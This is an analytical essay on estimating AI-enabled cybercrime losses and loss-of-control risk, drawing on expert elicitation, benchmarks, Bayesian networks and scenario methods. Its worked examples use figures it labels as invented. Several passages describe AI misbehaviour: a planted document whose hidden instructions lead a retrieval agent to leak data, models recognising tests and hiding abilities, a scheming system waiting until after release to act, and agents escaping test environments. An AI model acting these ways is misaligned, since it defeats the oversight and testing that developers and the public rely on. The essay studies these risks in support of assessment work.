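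### Fifty groups and five steps

Suppose 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year. Each attempt has five steps with a 50% chance of success, and completing all five does $2 million of damage (all the figures in this example are invented). If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and the expected yearly loss is

50 × 20 × 0.5⁵ × $2 million = $62.5 million.

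If AI modestly improves the chance of success at each step, to 60%, the chance of completing all five rises to 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The expected loss rises to about $156 million, 2.5 times what it was before.

But the steps might succeed or fail together, perhaps because an attacker who can beat one of a company's defences can beat them all. The chance of success is then 50%, and the expected loss is $1 billion even without AI. Dropping the independence assumption multiplies the loss by 16, far more than the uplift did. It also makes the uplift smaller, since raising the chance of success from 50% to 60% increases the loss by only a fifth.

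Real attacks probably lie in between. Suppose half the groups are skilled, with a 90% chance of success at each step, and half are novices, with a 10% chance. The average chance at each step is still 50%, but the skilled groups complete all five steps 59% of the time, so the expected loss is about $590 million. In every row of the table below, AI raises the average chance of success at each step from 50% to 60%.

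| How the steps are related | Yearly loss without AI | Yearly loss with AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $62.5 million | $156 million | 149% |
| Half the groups are skilled, and AI helps only the novices | $590 million | $593 million | Under 1% |
| Half the groups are skilled, and AI helps both halves equally | $590 million | $1 billion | 69% |
| All five succeed or fail together | $1 billion | $1.2 billion | 20% |

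The two middle rows differ only in whom the AI helps. Novices whose chance of success at each step rises from 10% to 30% still almost never complete all five steps, while skilled groups whose chance rises from 90% to 100% always do. The average uplift per step is therefore not enough to calculate the increase in losses.

SaferAI's formula can allow for this. Its experts estimate the chance of each step given that the attacker has completed the previous one:

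P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₂) × …

The formula is exact if attackers can reach a step only by completing all the earlier ones, and if the experts allow for what earlier successes reveal about the attacker. For the mixture of skilled groups and novices, the correct probabilities without AI are 50%, 82%, 89%, 90% and 90%. They rise because most groups that get past the first step are skilled. An expert who answered 50% for every step would underestimate the loss by a factor of more than nine. SaferAI reduces this problem by specifying the attackers' skill level in each scenario, though groups at the same level can still differ.

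The four main parameters can also affect one another. Murray and colleagues note that a higher chance of success could attract more attackers, an effect their models leave out. If the uplift to 60% also drew in 25 more groups, the loss in the independent case would be $233 million instead of $156 million. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* made a similar objection, adding that victims who lose too much money will improve their defences. The reply was that the objection was valid, but that asking experts for the total directly would probably not work better, because they often disagree about what even narrow questions mean.

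In their paper on the workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models treat parameters as independent, rarely with good reason. AI capabilities tend to improve together, so an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Estimating every correlation would take a lot of work, since five parameters form 10 pairs and ten form 45. Some participants doubted that the available data could support such detailed models. Modelling one important shared cause may be a reasonable compromise. The mixture above represented skill with only three numbers: the share of skilled groups and a success rate for each half.

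### From a hacking puzzle to a probability

SaferAI had already tried its fifth step in a two-hour online workshop, which Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. The scenario was an attack by criminals on a large American company, and the experts estimated only the chance that the criminals would succeed in creating and deploying malware. The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. It records how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, which gives a rough measure of difficulty. The organisers chose five puzzles that had taken the fastest teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours.

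Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%. The experts estimated 30–35% with the AI models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. If nothing else in the attack changed, the expected loss would be 1.2 to 1.4 times as large with the models of the time and 1.6 to 2.6 times as large with the more capable model.

The panel was small and its members disagreed widely. Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. The organisers also discarded the answers of two experts who had misread the question. Participants had only 15 minutes per puzzle to judge what solving it would mean for a real attack. That judgement is hard because a competition puzzle has a known solution and nobody is defending the system.

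### Nine scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the full method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The team used Cybench and a second benchmark, BountyBench, which tests whether AI models can find, exploit or repair real software flaws. They approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, each specialist had to estimate ten parameters at five levels of AI capability, for a total of 50 estimates per round.

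Repeating this for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so for the other eight, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five different security specialists, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible figures.

The study compares the baseline with two levels of AI: the best models of October 2025 and a hypothetical model that can solve all the benchmark tasks. The 2025 models raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. The hypothetical model raised losses further.

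The team also calculated how much each parameter contributed to the increase. Because the parameters are multiplied together, their contributions add up on a logarithmic scale. For example, if AI increased the number of attackers by half and doubled their chance of success, the loss would triple. The extra attackers would account for ln 1.5 / ln 3, or 37%, of the increase, and the higher chance of success for the other 63%. The parameter that contributed most varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker.

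In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the 2025 models appeared to reduce the expected loss. The language model gave one possible reason, which is that unreliable AI tools might mislead skilled attackers. But part of the fall came from the way it stated its uncertainty. For quantities such as damage, the team calculates the mean from the lowest value a, the most likely value m and the highest value b:

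mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6.

Suppose the baseline damage is most likely $2 million but could be anything from $1 million to $15 million (invented figures), with a mean of $4 million. If the language model's estimate with AI raises the most likely damage to $2.5 million but has a range of only $1.5 million to $3.5 million, the mean falls to $2.5 million. The expected loss falls even though the most likely damage rises, because the range no longer includes the worst outcomes. Murray and colleagues found that the language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline in these scenarios.

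Both the specialists and the language model estimated the ransomware scenario for small companies, so their results can be compared directly. Their probabilities were close, differing by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. But for quantities such as the number of attackers, the language model's estimates were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, and the specialists' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the language model's. The results for the other eight scenarios might therefore have been much higher if human specialists had estimated them, though nobody knows whose estimates are closer to the truth.

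The specialists also disagreed, especially about quantities and about the most capable AI. The mean of the simulated totals was higher than three-quarters of the values, so a minority of very high estimates determined much of the result. One specialist's figure for AI-assisted attackers was only a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every benchmark task. SaferAI gave all nine specialists equal weight. Seed questions like those used for the ice sheets might have shown whether the highest estimates came from people who are usually right about cybercrime.

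The study also assumes that every attacker has full access to the AI model and that defenders don't respond, both of which tend to raise the estimates. Its nine scenarios leave out some of the most costly attacks, such as a self-spreading worm that destroys data, which tends to lower them. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models that case and concludes that the main obstacle for attackers is developing a way to exploit widely used software without any action by its users.

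Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures but think the results can help to rank priorities. Even a ranking can depend on the assumption that the steps are independent. In the example with 50 groups, suppose a government can either improve defences, which cuts the chance that each step succeeds from 50% to 45%, or make arrests that put 15 of the groups out of business. Arrests cut the loss by 30% whether or not the steps are independent. Better defences cut it by 41% if the steps are independent, but by only 10% if they succeed or fail together.

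### Benchmarks that models outgrow

In SaferAI's method, experts estimate the risk from future models in advance. When a developer releases a new model, an analyst can run the benchmark and look up the corresponding risk estimate without assembling another panel. This works until models can solve the hardest tasks the experts considered.

AI models have approached that point quickly. Murray and colleagues report that GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 20% in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 55% that autumn. On BountyBench, the best score they used was only 12.5%. By December 2026, the models the study treated as state of the art were more than a year old. The breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026 also resembled real attacks more closely than solving a puzzle does. The study's results for its hypothetical model are therefore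 probably a better guide to current risk than its results for the models of October 2025.

Once several models can solve every task in the benchmark, they all get the same risk estimate, even if one is much better at hacking than the others. SaferAI would then need harder tests and new estimates from its experts. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe also worried that models can recognise when they are being tested and that developers can tailor models to a benchmark. They wanted tests designed for particular risk scenarios, and some pointed to the simulated networks on which Britain's AI Security Institute tests models. Experts would have to guess less with such tests, because breaking into a simulated company resembles the step they have to estimate.

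### Modelling causes and thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, starts by examining the thresholds at which AI developers say a model needs extra safeguards. Many of these thresholds rely on undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant", but a few contain numbers. The developer Magic refers to a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks, and an early OpenAI draft used a doubling of attackers' productivity, which the company later dropped. Even a precise cut-off treats a model just below it as safe and one just above it as dangerous, though the two may be almost equally risky.

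The Berkeley group proposes using a Bayesian network to estimate the probability of crossing a threshold. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values. SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks, but mainly to multiply probabilities along a chain of attack steps. The Berkeley network would combine the conditions that make attacks easier or harder, such as how convincingly AI writes, how skilled the attackers are and how quickly defenders adapt.

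To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the threshold is a doubling of phishing losses within a year. Suppose also that there is a 60% chance that criminals will have AI that writes highly convincing messages, and separately a 70% chance that email filters will stop most of these messages.

| Do criminals have convincing AI? | Do filters work? | Chance of this combination | Chance that losses double |
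|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 42% | 10% |
| Yes | No | 18% | 60% |
| No | Yes | 28% | 2% |
| No | No | 12% | 10% |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives a 17% chance that losses double. If tests then show that criminals have such an AI, that chance rises to 25%. If defenders instead raise the chance of working filters to 90%, the chance that losses double falls to 10%. Analysts can also use the network to infer causes from outcomes. If losses do double, the chance that the filters failed rises from 30% to 72%, so investigators would have reason to check the filters first.

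Including defences changes the risk estimate because AI helps defenders as well as attackers. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54% of recipients clicked on links in targeted emails written by AI, about the same as for emails by human experts and far more than the 12% for ordinary phishing. The researchers who ran the experiment also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97% of phishing messages without flagging any legitimate messages. An analyst needs both results, because the click rate alone would overestimate the risk to companies with such a filter, and the detection rate applies only to those companies.

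A network can also represent shared causes directly. Attackers' skill could be a single variable with arrows to all five steps in the earlier example, so that learning about one step changes the estimates for the others. But a network can require many probabilities. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight, and one with ten needs 1,024. Standard networks also can't contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

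Much of the evidence for the tables would come from experts and from security companies, which may exaggerate threats to sell their products. Even a perfect network could not show whether a 17% chance of doubled losses is tolerable. Jackson and colleagues think society should decide that, and note that the people exposed to the risk usually have little say in it.

The two approaches suit different decisions. An insurer, or a government comparing prevention budgets, needs an estimate of losses in dollars, which SaferAI's method provides. A developer deciding whether to release a model may only need to know how likely the model is to cross a threshold. According to Jackson and colleagues, workshop participants largely agreed that the field will need several models. They also hoped that agreement between differently built models would justify more confidence. But as with the hurricane models,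 agreement is weaker evidence when the models share data, and both approaches currently depend on the same few benchmarks and a small pool of experts.

### Checking predictions against the losses of 2026

Cybercrime is common enough that some predictions could be checked against what happened. Murray and colleagues argue that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses hardly change, its parameters need review. The FBI published its 2025 cybercrime figures in 2026, so its 2026 figures should appear in 2027. Those figures could rule out very large errors in a model's predictions, but smaller ones would be hard to detect.

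One reason is that SaferAI's estimates describe a world in which every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI. Suppose AI doubles the losses each criminal causes, but only 30% of criminals use it (invented figures). Total losses would rise by 30%. Ransom payments and recovery costs can change sharply from year to year for other reasons, so an analyst could easily mistake such a rise for ordinary variation, or mistake ordinary variation for an effect of AI.

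The published losses may also measure something different from SaferAI's estimates of economic damage, because the FBI's ransomware figures leave out much of that damage. The workshop participants warned that damage estimates vary greatly between sources, which makes backtesting (checking a model's predictions against past outcomes) difficult even where records exist.

No one can observe what losses in 2026 would have been without AI. SaferAI took most of its baseline figures from the preceding two or three years, assuming that AI gave criminals little help then. That period is getting further away, and companies' defences, criminals' business methods and policing have all changed since. Jackson and colleagues suggest that experiments with recruited participants may eventually be the only way to measure uplift.

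Totals can also hide errors that cancel out. If AI doubled the number of attacks while better defences halved their chance of success, losses would stay the same. An analyst looking only at losses might conclude that AI had made no difference, even though a prediction of twice as many attacks would have been right.

Testing the parameters separately would therefore be better. In one of SaferAI's models, each ransomware group carries out many more attacks that combine encryption with data theft once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Murray and colleagues think the increase should be large enough for security companies to notice. Firms such as Google and Microsoft, which see huge numbers of attacks, might also be able to tell whether particular steps are succeeding more often. Such counts are steadier than losses, which a few very expensive attacks can dominate. SaferAI could make the test stricter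 by publishing in advance how many attacks it expects and when.

Controlled experiments would supply the missing baseline. Researchers could ask one group to attack a simulated network with AI and another to attack it without, then compare the results with a prediction registered beforehand. The larger the predicted effect, the fewer participants they would need. By a standard calculation, they would need about 330 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 35%, the top of the pilot panel's range for the models of early 2025. They would need only about 20 in each group for the same chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 65%, the top of the panel's range for a model that solves the hardest puzzles. But researchers could not realistically recruit the state hackers in the espionage scenario for any experiment.

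For the Berkeley approach, Jackson and colleagues suggest giving a network the information available before a known incident and checking whether the network would have predicted the incident. One candidate is a 2025 case in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI agent to extort money from 17 organisations within a month. This would be a weak test if the network's builders already knew about the case. Testing would also have to include periods without attacks, because a network that always predicted an attack would pass every test based on attacks alone.

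Rare attacks, such as sabotage of a large power plant, provide too few cases for any of these comparisons. Jackson and colleagues note that nobody can show that a model of catastrophes is accurate without the outcomes it is meant to help prevent. They suggest testing parts of the model and using sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the result changes when one input changes. In the example with 50 groups and independent steps, overestimating the damage per attack by 10% raises the expected loss by 10%, while overestimating the chance of success at every step by 10% raises it by 61%. An analyst with a limited budget should therefore check the success rates first.

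## AI failures without precedent: listing the scenarios before pricing them

SaferAI could divide a ransomware attack into steps because criminals have carried out thousands of these attacks. Loss of control has no such record. The escapes from test environments in 2026 are examples of how it might begin, but an analyst has to imagine the rest and can't tell how many scenarios are missing from the list.

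### Unknown odds and unknown outcomes

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. A gambler with a loaded die knows the six possible results but not, at first, how often each will come up. A thousand throws would give a good estimate of the odds. *Dark Speculation*, by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and three co-authors, describes frontier AI as a case where analysts can't list all the possible events either.

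An analyst needs a full list of outcomes to write down a probability distribution, because a distribution divides 100% among outcomes that don't overlap and together cover everything that could happen. Suppose an analyst lists three AI catastrophes with yearly chances of 0.5%, 0.3% and 0.2%, and gives the other 99% to "no catastrophe". The 99% is right only if no fourth kind of catastrophe exists. Adding "some other catastrophe" makes the list complete, but the analyst has no evidence on whether its chance is 0.01% or 5%, and can't estimate the loss from an event that nobody has described.

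An incomplete list can still support comparisons. If the three estimates are right, the first catastrophe is 2.5 times as likely as the third, regardless of which scenarios are missing from the list. A government could use the list to decide which of the three to work on first, but not to conclude that the total risk is 1% a year.

Reactor analysts had a milder version of this problem. They overlooked some paths to core damage but knew core damage was the outcome to look for. Drug regulators also know most of the outcomes to look for. A new drug may harm the liver more often than expected, but doctors can recognise liver damage and know roughly what it costs to treat. Carpenter's team points out that medicine took over a century to develop the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems needed to count such harms.

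The team also warns against assuming that the worst event on record is the worst possible, a mistake the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem. Japan's mapmakers made a similar mistake before the Tohoku earthquake.

### Listing hazards by aspect

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a systematic way to list scenarios. Engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can with a reactor, so the method starts from four broad categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, and domain knowledge is the information it has about risky subjects such as biology. Affordances are the tools, access and surroundings that let it act, such as an internet connection. Impact domains are the people, institutions and ecosystems it could harm. The paper divides these categories into about 60 narrower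 "aspects".

Assessors take each aspect in turn and imagine it at the highest level plausible for the system, holding the others fixed. For instance, they might consider what a coding agent could do if it planned much better than expected but had the same tools. They look for harm from competence, where the system succeeds at something dangerous, and harm from incompetence, where it fails at something useful. The two can combine, as when a system plans very well but misunderstands a safety rule.

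More thorough assessments also examine pairs of aspects, since an agent with both hacking skills and privileged access is more dangerous than one with either alone. Sixty aspects make nearly 1,800 pairs and over 34,000 groups of three. For larger groups, Wisakanto and colleagues advise working from known and imagined threats instead of trying every combination.

This procedure makes it harder to overlook a whole area. An assessor who worries mainly about hacking also has to think about ecosystems and public trust. But it can't make the list complete, which Wisakanto and colleagues consider impossible. The hazards in their taxonomy are only examples, which assessors must supplement. They chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

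### A poisoned document

Assessors next turn each hazard into a pathway from the system to a harm. One of the paper's examples is an AI agent that consults a store of documents before answering questions.

| Part of the pathway | What happens |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | The agent can add outside documents to its store |
| First hazard | An attacker submits a document with hidden instructions |
| Intermediate step | The agent processes the document and stores it |
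| Propagation | During a routine query, the agent retrieves the document and follows the instructions |
| Final hazard | The agent sends sensitive data to an outsider |
| Harm | People lose their privacy |

Assessors can also build the pathway backwards from the harm, as reactor analysts do with fault trees. They then estimate the chance of the harm within a chosen period, often by multiplying the conditional probabilities of the steps. To continue with invented figures, suppose there is a 5% chance that an attacker plants such a document this year, and that the agent followed hidden instructions in 30% of trials. Suppose also that if the agent follows them, there is a 50% chance that the data get out before anyone notices. The chance of a breach this year is then 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75%.

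The framework has nine likelihood levels, most of which cover a factor of ten, and six severity levels, which range from one death or $10 million in damage to 500 million deaths or more. A 0.75% chance falls in the likelihood band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and a $300 million breach falls in the second severity level. A standard table converts these two levels into a risk level of 4 on a scale from 0 to 9.

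The final report card shows the highest risk level for each group of aspects and overall. It also sorts the scenarios into six kinds of damage to society, such as failing infrastructure or a breakdown of government. A separate log records the assumptions and evidence behind each estimate, so a reader who doubts the 30% can look up the trials it came from.

### What the likelihood bands rest on

Every figure in the poisoned-document scenario could come from tests or security records. For loss of control, assessors have to rely much more on theory and expert judgement. Wisakanto and colleagues use wide bands to avoid false precision, and argue that a reasoned order-of-magnitude estimate is more useful than calling a risk "plausible".

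The uncertainty grows when assessors multiply the probabilities of several steps. If they know only that each of three steps has a chance between 1% and 10%, the chance of all three lies between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 1,000. That range covers three likelihood levels. An assessor who records only one of them claims to know the chance of the whole pathway more precisely than the chances of its steps.

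Likelihood also has surprisingly little effect on the risk level of the worst scenarios, as this excerpt from the conversion table shows.

| Likelihood | At least 20 deaths | At least 40,000 deaths | At least 500 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 in 10 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 3 | 6 |

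A scenario that would kill 500 million people gets a risk level of at least 6, even if its chance is only 1 in 100 million. This is a reasonable way to stop assessors from dismissing such scenarios. But once they have imagined a disaster that large, its risk level depends mostly on its severity. A safeguard that made the disaster 100 times less likely might lower the level only from 8 to 7.

The report card doesn't measure total risk, because it shows only the highest level among the scenarios. Suppose an assessor lists 100 unrelated scenarios, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing 40,000 people (invented figures). The chance that at least one happens is about 5%. A single scenario with that chance would be level 7, but the report card shows level 5. The advantage of this method is that it doesn't require a complete list, since the highest level among the known scenarios is meaningful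 even if others are missing.

When assessors in a team disagree, they compare their reasons and revise their estimates. The framework then uses the highest remaining estimate to avoid underestimating the risk. It does not score assessors on questions with known answers, although its reviewers suggested adding such calibration exercises.

Some of the reference examples could also mislead them. The table's example for the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 is rolling two sixes three times in a row, but the chance of that is about 1 in 47,000. The table also has no band for chances between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion.

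*The PRA for AI Workbook Tool*, the web page for the framework's spreadsheet, describes an alpha version from November 2024 and lists a detailed case study among planned additions. Without such studies, it is hard to know whether two teams assessing the same model would produce similar report cards.

### One team to write, another to price

Carpenter's team proposes a procedure that would give an insurer or a finance ministry an expected loss, which a report card doesn't. The procedure starts from the US Treasury's yearly question to insurers about an imaginary terrorist attack and adds an estimate of how likely the attack is.

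An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or part of a government, writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters estimates the catastrophe's probability and the loss it would cause. The underwriters also update their estimates for disasters that have happened. The agency combines these figures, publishes them with the story, and then writes another story.

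The paper sorts catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. Each new story moves an event from the unimagined group to the imagined one. If the event later happens, it moves to the observed group, as the escape of AI agents from their tests did in 2026. The model assumes that imagined events are never forgotten.

For each kind of catastrophe, the paper uses the compound Poisson model familiar from insurance. It also includes a term for gradual harm, but the procedure deliberately ignores this term, so a slow erosion of public trust would not affect the estimate. The expected yearly loss from sudden catastrophes is

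λ_O × ξ_O + λ_I × ξ_I,

where λ is the yearly rate, ξ is the average loss per event, O stands for observed catastrophes and I for imagined ones. The paper calls this the process-knowable risk estimate. It leaves out the unimagined catastrophes, since nobody can estimate their rate or their losses.

Carpenter's team compares this estimate with that of an analyst who relies on history. Such an analyst may still hear about some imagined catastrophes, so the model includes a share π of the expected loss from those catastrophes, λ_I × ξ_I, in the analyst's estimate. The historical estimate is therefore lower by (1 − π) × λ_I × ξ_I.

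Suppose, using invented figures, that observed incidents cost an average of $10 million a year. The underwriters think the imagined catastrophes happen once a century and cost $5 billion each, which adds $50 million a year and brings the combined estimate to $60 million. If π is 20%, the historical analyst's estimate is $10 million + 0.2 × $50 million = $20 million, which is $40 million lower.

The paper calls this gap the historical analyst's "bias", but it measures the gap against the underwriters' estimate, not the true value. The next table shows what happens if the underwriters are wrong about the rate, but it leaves out catastrophes that no one has imagined.

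| True yearly rate of imagined catastrophes | True expected loss | Combined estimate ($60 million) | Historical estimate ($20 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $15 million | $45 million too high | $5 million too high |
| 0.01 | $60 million | Correct | $40 million too low |
| 0.02 | $110 million | $50 million too low | $90 million too low |

Suppose the historical analyst leaves out imagined catastrophes. Adding the underwriters' estimate for them brings the total closer to the truth only if that estimate is less than twice the correct figure. This is hard to achieve when even careful assessors use bands that span a factor of ten. A cautious regulator might still prefer an estimate that is too high to one that is too low.

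The paper's other results also depend on particular assumptions.

| Result | Main assumption |
|---|---|
| History alone underestimates the expected loss | The underwriters are right on average, and the historical analyst can't do better |
| History alone also underestimates how much losses vary | The underwriters' rates and loss sizes for imagined catastrophes are realistic |
| Separate underwriters correct alarmist stories | The underwriters' errors shrink as the imagined disaster grows |
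| Early rounds bring the most benefit | Other analysts gradually learn of the same scenarios anyway |
| The agency can tell when to stop | It has stable expectations about the next catastrophe that nobody has imagined |

The first assumption has the most influence. Carpenter's team considers errors in the loss estimates but assumes they average out to zero, so they make the result less precise without pushing it up or down. If the underwriters all made the same mistake, more rounds would not remove it.

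The procedure also needs a rule for when two stories describe different catastrophes. The paper's formulas average the estimates for stories of the same kind, then add up the averages. Two stories that each imply an expected loss of $10 million a year therefore contribute $10 million if they count as versions of the same catastrophe and $20 million if they don't.

### Vivid stories

A detailed story can make a disaster seem more likely than it is. Touzet and colleagues warn that people judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind, so experts may overestimate a heavily discussed theoretical risk.

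Each detail added to a scenario should lower its probability. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance this year that an AI agent disables a hospital's computers. The chance that it does so in winter, through a faulty update, while the backup system is down, can't be higher than 2%. If each of these three details has an even chance given the ones before it, the probability is 0.25%. An underwriter who estimates 4% because the longer story is more convincing has made a logical error as well as a poor guess.

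Detailed scenarios cause few problems in the Treasury's exercise because insurers estimate only the loss, but they are awkward for underwriters who must also estimate a probability. A bomb at a particular street corner at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday has almost no chance of happening, so underwriters have to decide whether the scenario stands for any such bomb in Atlanta or any in the United States. *Dark Speculation* leaves open how much of a scenario is needed to estimate its loss and frequency.

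Carpenter's team replies that separating the two jobs protects against exaggeration, because underwriters who didn't write the story can be sceptical of it and give it a low probability. This probably helps, since people tend to defend their own ideas. But the underwriters have no better record of AI catastrophes to work from than the writers do. The team acknowledges that if both groups are too anxious, the procedure could lead a regulator to ban a system because of a bad estimate, a mistake the historical analyst might have avoided. Scoring the underwriters on seed questions, as the ice-sheet researchers did with glaciologists, would at least reveal some of the overconfident ones.

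A scenario can be useful without a reliable probability, as the Treasury's Atlanta scenario is. One example in the paper is a terrorist's chemical attack on the New York subway with help from an AI model. The attacker has to ask the model for that help, so a government could arrange for developers to report such requests.

### Disasters nobody has imagined

Writing more scenarios reduces the number of unimagined catastrophes, but nobody can tell how many remain. A team that has written 50 scenarios may have five left to find or 5,000.

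When events are frequent, statisticians can estimate the chance that the next one will be of a kind not yet seen. The Good-Turing method does this by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events. If 100 AI incidents include 12 such kinds, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 12%. This could be a useful check on a list of minor failures. The method can't be applied to catastrophes that haven't happened, and imagined scenarios can't replace the missing observations because they aren't a random sample of the possible ones.

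Carpenter's team accepts that writers will favour dramatic events, subjects they understand and variations on familiar stories. It recommends using varied teams and auditing their methods, and argues that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios. This is a good argument for planning defences but a weaker one for estimating losses, because overestimating the expected loss from one scenario can make the total less accurate. The team treats scenarios nobody has imagined as a quantity from outside the model. It also admits that analysts who have written many stories might become overconfident and underestimate that quantity.

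Wisakanto and colleagues likewise say that their framework can't fully address unknown risks. They recommend leaving an ample margin for them but have no formula for its size. A developer could double its risk estimate or multiply it by 100, and no data would show which was closer to the true risk.

### AI systems that respond to testing

Wisakanto and colleagues note that AI models are increasingly able to detect tests and adapt to them. A fault in a pump, by contrast, doesn't depend on whether an inspector is watching. They compare modelling an advanced AI to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

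Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model would misuse its access if it could (the figures here are invented). The developer runs ten independent tests, each with a 50% chance of exposing such a model. If a dangerous model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere, it has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing all ten. Ten passes therefore reduce the developer's estimate from 10% to about 0.01%.

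Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a dangerous model would recognise every test and behave well. Ten passes would then reduce the 10% only to about 5%, and another thousand tests of the same kind would hardly lower it further. To make more progress, the developer would need a test that the model doesn't recognise or a method that doesn't depend on its behaviour.

Tests are better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than at showing that it lacks one. Wisakanto and colleagues let assessors lower a scenario's likelihood if there is good evidence that the model can't perform a necessary step. Failing a test is weak evidence of this, because the testers may have used the wrong instructions or tools, or the model may have hidden what it can do.

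The paper proposes combining tests with other evidence, such as examining the model's internal workings and projecting how its abilities will grow. Internal evidence would be especially valuable because a model's workings may be harder to disguise than its answers. But Touzet and colleagues judge that such methods have so far done little to reduce uncertainty about how models will behave.

Scenario writing could affect which disaster happens. Carpenter's team raises the possibility that a misaligned AI system, meaning one whose goals conflict with those of the people in charge, might avoid the actions its overseers have prepared for and choose one nobody has imagined. The team suggests keeping some scenarios secret from AI systems, but concedes that secrecy would make it harder for experts to share and combine their work. Each round of the procedure normally ends with publishing the story,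 which can easily end up in the data used to train later models. Human attackers could also learn from it.

The possibility that an AI system is scheming is also a problem for the Poisson model, which assumes a constant rate of events. Carpenter's team suggests that a constant rate may suit such a system, because it would try not to give any warning before it acted. But it might also wait for a good opportunity. Its rate of harmful actions would then be near zero during testing and could rise sharply after release, so a long period without incidents would be weak evidence about the years that followed.

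### Limits set without probabilities

Engineers can sometimes rule out an accident without knowing its probability, by requiring a system to withstand a particular fault however rarely it occurs. For instance, a regulator could require a reactor to stay cool after losing any one of its generators, and an inspector could check this by switching off each generator in turn.

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They found that each combines probabilistic estimates with deterministic guarantees meant to rule out events society considers unacceptable. They want the same combination for advanced AI.

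A guarantee can partly avoid the problem of an incomplete list of scenarios, because engineers have to define the forbidden outcome but not every route to it. Suppose a bank's computers reject any payment above $10,000 unless a person has approved it with a physical key. An AI agent working for the bank then can't make a larger payment on its own, whatever its goals are and however it behaved in tests. But the guarantee doesn't cover smaller payments, so the agent could still send 100 of them. The guarantee also depends on the engineers' assumptions, which would be wrong if the agent persuaded somebody to use the key or exploited a flaw in the bank's software.

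Loss of control is much harder to define than a large payment. People may gradually come to rely on a system until they can't do without it, and no single action marks the point at which they lost control. Nobody can give strong guarantees about how today's models will behave, either, because nobody has a blueprint of them. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that engineers can prove safe. Until that research succeeds, it is more realistic to set firm limits on a model's surroundings, such as its network connections, spending and access to laboratories, than on its behaviour.

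Touzet and colleagues also describe a ladder of methods for dealing with uncertainty, taken from the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell. The lowest rungs are to identify a hazard, work out the worst case and set a plausible upper bound on the damage. These require no probabilities, and they may be enough to justify a ban on connecting an untested model to a power grid. The higher rungs require a best estimate, then a full curve of possible losses, and finally a family of curves that shows how much experts disagree.

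An absolute limit also has drawbacks. Without any idea of the probability, a regulator can't tell whether an expensive rule prevents a likely disaster or an almost impossible one. The regulator also has to allow for the chance that the guarantee rests on a mistake, as Ord and colleagues' argument about flawed calculations implies. Somebody also has to decide which outcomes are unacceptable, a choice Touzet and colleagues leave to policymakers. In the system they sketch, developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the work, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance.

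### Expected loss and extinction

Expected loss is most useful for losses that happen repeatedly, such as motor claims. It is less useful for human extinction, which can happen only once and would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation.

The compound Poisson model doesn't fit extinction, which can happen only once. At a rate of 2% a year, the model predicts an average of two extinctions per century, but the chance of extinction within the century would be about 86%.

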